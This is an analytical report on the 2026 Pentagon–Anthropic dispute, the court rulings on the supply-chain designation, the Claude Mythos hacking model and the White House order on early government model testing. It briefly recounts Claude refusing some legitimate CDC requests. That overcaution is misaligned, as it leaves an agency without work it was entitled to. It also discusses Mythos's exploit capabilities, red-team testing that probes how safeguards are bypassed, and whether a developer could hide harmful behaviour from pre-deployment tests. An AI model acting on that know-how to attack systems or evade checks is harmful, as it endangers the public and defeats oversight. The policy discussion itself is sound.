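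In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons, and from December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with Michael about them by email. Amodei wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

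On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Michael later also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that his company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

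Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

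Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal finding on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

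### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with different wording, and Congress had assigned challenges under each to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, and the two cases had opposite results.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
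| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the designation | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin sets it aside | 25 September: the judges uphold it, 2-1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Anthropic's win stands | The designation stands; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

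In August Judge Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. In his memorandum, Michael had based that distrust largely on what Anthropic said in public, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government may not impose sweeping penalties for such speech. She also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand.

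Lin thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it was free to choose another supplier.

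In September, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, and Katsas accepted that Anthropic might act "with noble intentions". When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", he answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

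Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the same passage of the law lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that Congress had deceptive, subversive acts in mind. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its own contract is not committing such acts. She also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant the law to address.

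The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. They conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while Katsas found that it was responding to the company's refusal of an essential contract term. The timing does little to show who is right, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was both speech and the refusal. Hegseth's announcement supports Lin, since he complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" as well as the contract. The Pentagon's strongest evidence is that it took no action against Anthropic in the years when the company campaigned for AI safety and accepted defence work on agreed terms.

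On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

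### Was the Pentagon right to want no conditions?

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals case, from groups that included former defence officials, retired officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The only brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. One can accept this argument without thinking Anthropic would commit sabotage.

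Two episodes support Thayer's point. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander could reasonably see this as putting a company in the chain of command. Earlier in 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Still, the episode showed that a company's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work even when nobody intends them to.

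Anthropic replies that it was describing what its product could safely do. This is convincing on autonomous weapons, since the developer has tested the model and knows more than most buyers about how it fails. It's weaker on surveillance, where Amodei also gave a technical reason but much of his objection was that the law permits things it ought to forbid. In a January essay he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". Hegseth had a fair point that elected officials should decide such questions. Civil-liberties groups could answer that Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, and that until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints.

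Even if the Pentagon was right to want a contract without conditions, it could have got one by buying from another company. The designation went much further. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Katsas defended the broad exclusion as a "clean break" that spared the Pentagon a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. That explains why Hegseth would remove Claude from military systems, but not why contractors should stop using it for unrelated work, as his February announcement demanded.

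The technical question is whether Anthropic could slip something harmful into a new version of Claude. Lin noted that a deployed model cannot change by itself and that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. To update Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government gave no reason in the record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. A determined developer might still get past them, but so might any other supplier of a model whose workings users cannot inspect. The risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but it hardly justifies singling out the one company that stated its limits openly.

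### The NSA keeps Mythos

Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before announcing Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. The NSA deployed it soon afterwards, according to news reports that Lin cited. An agency within Hegseth's department was therefore using the newest product of a company he had declared a supply-chain risk. By May, the NSA was using the model to search Microsoft products for flaws, according to Platformer.

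Senior NSA officials argued that it would be much harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos, Sanger and colleagues reported in August. The agency was also interested in using the model offensively, and current and former officials said that tests were under way to learn how well it could break into heavily protected foreign networks. An unnamed senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting Mythos down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

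These officials share the hawks' fear of China but reach a different conclusion about Anthropic. If Chinese hackers will soon have a comparable model, the Pentagon has only a short time to find its own weaknesses first, and removing Mythos would waste that time. This is a strong argument against an immediate ban, but it doesn't address Michael's worry about dependence. The more the NSA relies on Mythos, the more it would lose if Anthropic attached conditions to the next version. The NSA could reduce that risk by qualifying a rival's model as a substitute while continuing to use Mythos.

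The Pentagon meanwhile moved ahead with the ban. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. The Air Force was probably enforcing the original schedule. In a memorandum of 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days to remove the products, and that period ended on 1 September. Within a month of the letter, the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now.

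The timing suggests that the NSA's objections helped, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Contractors may also have complained that they couldn't meet the deadline, and Lin's ruling was still pending. The Pentagon had told private companies that Anthropic's software was too risky for their systems while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Anthropic's most powerful model on some of the government's most sensitive work.

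### Confusion in the other agencies

Civilian agencies reversed themselves too. They rushed to comply with Trump's order of 27 February. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. NASA ended at least some of its access. On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was "terminating all use of Anthropic products".

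Lin's injunction on 26 March suspended the government-wide ban, and Mythos then gave agencies a reason to return to Anthropic. On 17 April Bessent joined a White House meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff. Treasury had already expressed interest in getting Mythos, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. Both sides went in wanting to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. One unnamed official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another, clearly hostile to the company, said it was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and that it was succeeding.

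News reports around that time said the White House budget office was drawing up procedures for agencies to use the model, and that NASA was deploying it. But two months later, agency technology leaders were still complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to obtain or use Mythos, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. These leaders faced a presidential order that one court had suspended, a Pentagon designation that another court had left in force, and colleagues who were already using the product.

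### Do agencies that test a model judge it differently?

The NSA had tried Mythos on real security problems, while Hegseth and Michael dealt with Anthropic mainly as a party to a contract. Officials may come to trust a model once they have used it. The Pentagon's own history gives this some support, since the alarm there came from the officials negotiating the contract. Its security staff had vetted Anthropic at length, its evaluators had tested Claude, and the department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

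But Hegseth already believed Claude was capable. He praised it to its makers, and his threat to seize it under the Defense Production Act makes sense only if he thought the military needed it. More testing would have confirmed this belief. He also made his decision before Anthropic announced its new model, Mythos, so that model's abilities could not have influenced him. And Treasury expressed interest in Mythos before it had access, apparently because of what its officials had heard.

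The NSA's view probably differs more because of its work than because it tested Mythos. It breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it has a use for an AI that finds software flaws, and it would probably have wanted Mythos even if somebody else had done the tests. Testing did let its officials be specific about what the Pentagon would lose. Reporters don't attribute to them any argument that Anthropic had become more trustworthy. They argued that the ban made the Pentagon give up too much, while Michael's argument was about what the company might do later. Hegseth could have accepted everything they said about Mythos and still wanted to switch suppliers as soon as another had a model as good.

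Testing a model may also make an agency both more worried about it and more attached to it. The officials who have seen how well Mythos breaks into protected systems know best what it could do for China, and they also have the most to lose if their access ends. A military command with no hacking mission would be a better test of whether direct experience with the model changes officials' judgement of the supplier, because it could examine the model without needing it as much.

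## How did Claude Mythos change the White House's position?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies were to find and fix flaws in important software before other developers had models as good at hacking. Trump's administration had spent 2025 removing rules on AI, but eight weeks after the announcement he signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most powerful models early.

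### What the preview could do

To break into a computer, an attacker usually finds a flaw in its software and then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Anthropic's earlier models were fairly good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

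Anthropic also ran its models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst damage they could do on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten targets that had all the latest security fixes. Anthropic's researchers said Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000.

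Two other findings were probably more important for policy. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning, so the model could enable more people to carry out a serious attack. Anthropic also said that it had not trained Mythos specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading laboratory was pursuing. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

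Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic would not describe a flaw until the software's maker had fixed it. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had written them. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89 percent of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model had.

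The AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, tested Mythos independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then asked it to take over a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*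 (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version in May, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single release of Firefox, and that Opus 4.6 had found 22 for an earlier release.

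### Was the leap as large as Anthropic said?

Two weeks after the announcement, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate in which some security specialists suspected Anthropic of hyping an ordinary improvement. The sceptics could point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests, and that its launch had not led to a wave of attacks. They could also cite curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

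Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the fullest review of the public evidence, assesses the two steps of an attack separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that had rated the two models equal used an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

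Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale. Mythos did seem to raise fewer false alarms and judge better which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time.

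In June more than 100 security experts told the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", according to KIRO 7. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on models that many of them wanted to use, so they had a reason to play down the difference, but they may still have been right about rival models. If so, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic implied, but banks and power companies had even more reason to repair their systems quickly, since attackers would not need Mythos. The experts' evidence is therefore a stronger argument against restricting a single company than against worrying about the danger.

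### The first warnings came before the announcement

Anthropic privately briefed senior officials about Mythos before the public knew of it, a source told Reuters (*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). A week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC story cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

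In *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) of the Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account of what was probably the same call, although they placed it in April and listed slightly different participants. They reported that a White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance, who told the executives that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with attacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Cairncross were also on the call. If CNBC had the date right, Vance was reacting to a private briefing, not to the publicity around Mythos.

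On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice, though most were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models could do and were protecting themselves. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

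Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News three days later. He said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out." Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision, pending better safeguards. Hassett implied that the government had a say in the release, although no law gave it that control.

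### Why a threat to banks persuaded Treasury

Researchers had warned for years that advanced AI might be dangerous, but Treasury had no obvious reason to act on general warnings with no specific victim, date or department that should respond. Mythos threatened the software that banks run on, and Treasury is responsible for the stability of the financial system. If attackers emptied accounts or froze payments, Congress and the president would expect Bessent to explain why he had not prepared.

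Financial officials also already had ways of thinking about such a danger, and they could recognize it without accepting a theory about superintelligent machines. They classify the largest banks as systemically important because the failure of one could bring down others, and in recent years they have required banks to hold some capital against the risk of cyberattacks. Banks rely on many of the same operating systems and browsers, so a single unknown flaw could expose several of them at once. One of Anthropic's examples was a browser flaw that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

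Bessent could also respond easily. Telling bank chiefs to check their defences required no new law or agency, and he risked little by doing so even if Anthropic had exaggerated. An official who hears that AI may escape human control has no similarly easy first step, and the administration had campaigned against the remedies people usually propose, such as licences or a pause in development.

This explanation fits the events, but Bessent may never have considered and rejected the general warnings, since AI safety was not his job before 2026. The threat to banks also gave his department a large part in AI policy. The signed order put Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see why Treasury should run it rather than one of the government's cybersecurity or standards agencies, and suggested that the reason may have been Bessent's influence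 after Mythos. A wish for influence and a real fear for the banks would both have led him to act as he did in April, so his actions then don't show which motivated him.

### More access for the government, less for everyone else

Civilian departments wanted the model for their own work. The Treasury oversees banks and the Energy Department oversees the electric grid, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. But the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was an obstacle. Wiles and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April partly to find a way around it.

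A Trump adviser told Axios that everyone had been complaining, so the problem went to Wiles, who would hear Amodei out and decide what to believe. A person familiar with Bessent's thinking said Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company but saw a role for government. Both sides called the meeting productive, and the White House said they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. Trump seems to have had little to do with it. When asked about the meeting that day, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

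By the end of April, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the designation. One source described the guidance to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in." The same week, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies. About 50 organisations, including the NSA, had it, and Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

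Officials worried about security, since each new user would make the model more likely to leak or be misused. They also worried about computing power, because Sacks and others believed that Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. Presumably they feared that 70 more customers would slow the service for existing users, including the government.

The two reasons for waiting point to different policies. A shortage of computers ends when Anthropic gets more of them, but the security concern lasts until software makers have fixed the most dangerous flaws. The security argument was also weaker than it seems, because many of the companies waiting for access ran important systems and wanted to find the flaws in them. Keeping them out lowered the risk of a leak but left them less prepared for the next model, which might come from a company that did not ask permission. The White House had no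 formal power to stop the expansion, but it had asked Anthropic to wait. Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government in court, so it had good reason not to antagonize the White House.

OpenAI also consulted the administration before previewing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar abilities, and restricted who could use it. So by early May the government had a working system for reviewing the most powerful cyber models, but no written rules for it. Ramkumar and colleagues report that Cairncross, whom the White House had put in charge of the response, was frustrating officials who wanted more say in who got access.

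### From "FDA drug" to a cancelled ceremony

White House staff were by then drafting an executive order to formalize the arrangement. In the week before Trump's May summit in Beijing, Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, so the comparison suggested the power that the hands-off camp most feared. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, said that such a system would upend the president's policy. Wiles wrote on X that the White House would empower "innovators, not bureaucracy". Hassett soon told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", Axios reported.

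Hassett may have misspoken, or he may have described a stronger version that colleagues then dropped. The draft that leaked later in May contained nothing like the approval process for drugs. The day before the planned signing, The Daily Signal reported that the draft would postpone deciding what to do if testing found a model dangerous.

The White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had phoned Trump and reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could one day become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein place the call on the morning of 21 May, while Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*,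 citing Politico, says that he raised the industry's concerns on the Wednesday night, so he may have called twice.

Other people may have influenced Trump too. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign by Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Some reports said Trump was unhappy that the most famous chief executives were sending deputies to the ceremony. These explanations could all be true, along with Trump's own about keeping ahead of China.

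Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then began reviving the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes work through the last weekend of May and a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, which Wiles and Bessent attended in person and Sacks joined by phone. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off a decision forever. Trump concluded that the industry would accept 30 days of government access instead of 90 and approved the order that night. He signed it the next day without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

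### What changed between the draft and the order

The signed order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is nearly identical to the May draft, which Gizmodo published in full. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR to its clients, found only two notable differences, and a line-by-line comparison supports that finding.

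| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | The same |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The NSA's director, after consulting others | The same |
| Government access | Up to 90 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before that |
| Duty on developers | None; the text rules out using this part of the order to create a licence | The same |
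| Commerce Department's role | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
| What happens if a model proves dangerous | No provision | No provision |

The comparison corrects some contemporary accounts of the order. An anonymous source had credited Sacks with making participation voluntary and limiting the order to advanced models, and Sacks publicly praised the ban on mandatory licensing, but all three provisions were already in the draft he helped to stop. His side may have won them earlier in May, but the call to Trump only shortened the period. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, wrote that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." Cooksey may undervalue the 60 days, which are the part of the order that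 burdens a participating developer most, although some companies had asked for a limit of 14 days.

Under the White House order, the government would see a model 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as banks or utilities that need time to protect themselves. Many news stories reported that the 30 days came before public release, but public release could come much later, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. Developers and officials choose the partners together, which gives the government some influence over which companies get an early advantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein consider this one of the order's drawbacks.

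The order is narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also very good at hacking. Its binding provisions apply to the government itself. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems, and the Department of Homeland Security had to help get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, nearly the same institutions Vance had worried about in the call with executives. The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

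The order has very little legal force over developers, since a company that declines to take part faces no penalty under it. But the clause against licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the administration used such a power to put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which critics said amounted to licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

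### The case for voluntary testing

Wiles and Bessent's reasoning has to be inferred from the order and from what they and their aides said. They thought other developers, some of them hostile or careless, would soon have models like Mythos. Defenders could find and fix flaws before then, but only if someone gave them the model first. US companies seemed willing to do this. The administration could get most of the benefit sooner by asking them than by requiring it, which would probably have needed an act of Congress and would have split the president's supporters.

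They also preferred a known procedure to improvising. One person in the industry told Axios that companies did not want to reinvent the process with every new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that stopping the May order left government access in place but moved it into private channels, on terms that officials set case by case. The dispute over 120 companies supports them, because Anthropic had already faced a good deal of official interference without any order, the very thing opponents of the order said they were protecting companies from.

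Bessent also had a diplomatic reason. WIRED reported that he wanted to explore a similar arrangement with China, and that those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. Such an agreement would answer Sacks's complaint that testing American models does nothing about Chinese ones, but only if China accepted it and each side could check that the other was complying.

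A voluntary system is weakest with the developers who most need testing, because a careless company can skip the tests, launch first and take customers from rivals that wait. The leading companies had reasons to cooperate in June 2026, since they wanted government contracts and feared something stricter, but those reasons could disappear. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a fiction and argued that such open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI. Both may be right about different companies, since a large defence supplier would find it hard to refuse and a developer with no government business could ignore the order.

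Thirty days is also short for the purpose. Anthropic's own policy is to wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to a software maker before publishing the details. By the time of the announcement, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos had found. In a month the government can learn what a model can do and warn people, but most repairs would have to happen while the trusted partners had the model. Ninety days would have been closer to the time repairs take, but it would have delayed each model by three months, and Chilson pointed out that companies had recently released six models within a period that long. The order could have let officials match the length of access to the number and seriousness of the flaws they found, but it allows this only within the 30-day limit.

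### Did officials change their minds, or did other officials take over?

Wiles and Bessent took over from Sacks just as the evidence of danger arrived, so it is hard to know how much the new leadership and the new evidence each contributed. If Sacks had still been running AI policy, he would probably have told banks to strengthen their defences and done nothing more. He said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that it was not one if everyone used the new tools to improve security. He still held up the order for twelve days from outside the White House staff.

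Vance held the same office throughout, so he is better evidence that Mythos changed someone's mind. Little more than a year after his Paris speech, a briefing on what the new models could do left him alarmed about particular places and institutions. His view of regulation changed much less, and in September he was still suspicious of companies that asked for it. Hassett also kept his job, and his comparison with the FDA suggests that he was willing, for at least a few days, to consider something much stronger than what the administration adopted.

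There is little evidence that Mythos changed Trump's mind about the danger. WIRED's account of the period between the cancelled ceremony and the signing mentions no new test or attack. Mythos was as dangerous on 21 May, when he refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he signed. In between, his aides shortened the period of government access and told him that the industry could accept it. He seems to have signed because the burden on the industry had become small enough, and he may not have feared AI any more than before.

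The officials who did become more worried had seen evidence of only one kind of danger. In both Anthropic's tests and the British ones, Mythos attacked because people told it to. An official who took every result seriously could conclude that criminals and foreign governments would soon have a powerful hacking tool, but would learn nothing about whether an AI system might act against the people running it. The order has the same limit, since its tests measure how well a model can hack but not whether it does what it is told.

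## Should civilian or intelligence agencies test the most powerful models?

While White House staff drafted the order on testing in spring 2026, other officials fought over who should do the tests. The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies. The Commerce Department, which already had a testing body called CAISI, opposed the plan. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's May article in the Washington Post, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, quoted a person who called the contest a "knife fight".

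Government testers use an unreleased model much as an attacker would. They might ask it to break into a practice network or plan a dangerous experiment, and then look for ways to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. This work requires early access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who understand the danger being tested.

### CAISI loses a director and a web page

CAISI had a head start because it had worked with developers since 2024, first as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns started on a Monday, and by Thursday the White House had pushed him out over his time at Anthropic, according to anonymous accounts in the Washington Post relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). *Trump Admin Changes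 Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding.

Wiles and Bessent had held their friendly meeting with Amodei the previous Friday. If the Post's sources are right, the White House was repairing relations with Anthropic while treating past employment there as grounds for dismissal. Such a rule would make it harder for CAISI to find qualified staff, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term.

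On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before their release. By the end of that week, its staff had taken the announcement offline after being ordered to do so without explanation. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

### The case for each side

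Commerce officials relied mainly on the companies' trust, because CAISI had no power to demand a model and needed developers to hand over their most valuable product voluntarily before release. The officials argued that developers would be less willing to give it to intelligence agencies, and that other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon. The second point matters to companies that sell abroad, since a foreign bank might reasonably wonder whether an intelligence agency that had examined a model had kept quiet about a flaw it hoped to use.

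A civilian centre can also publish its results. The British institute published its results on Mythos, which gave outsiders their first independent check on Anthropic's claims. If an intelligence agency had run the tests, Congress might have learned the results in a closed briefing, and the public would probably not have learned them at all.

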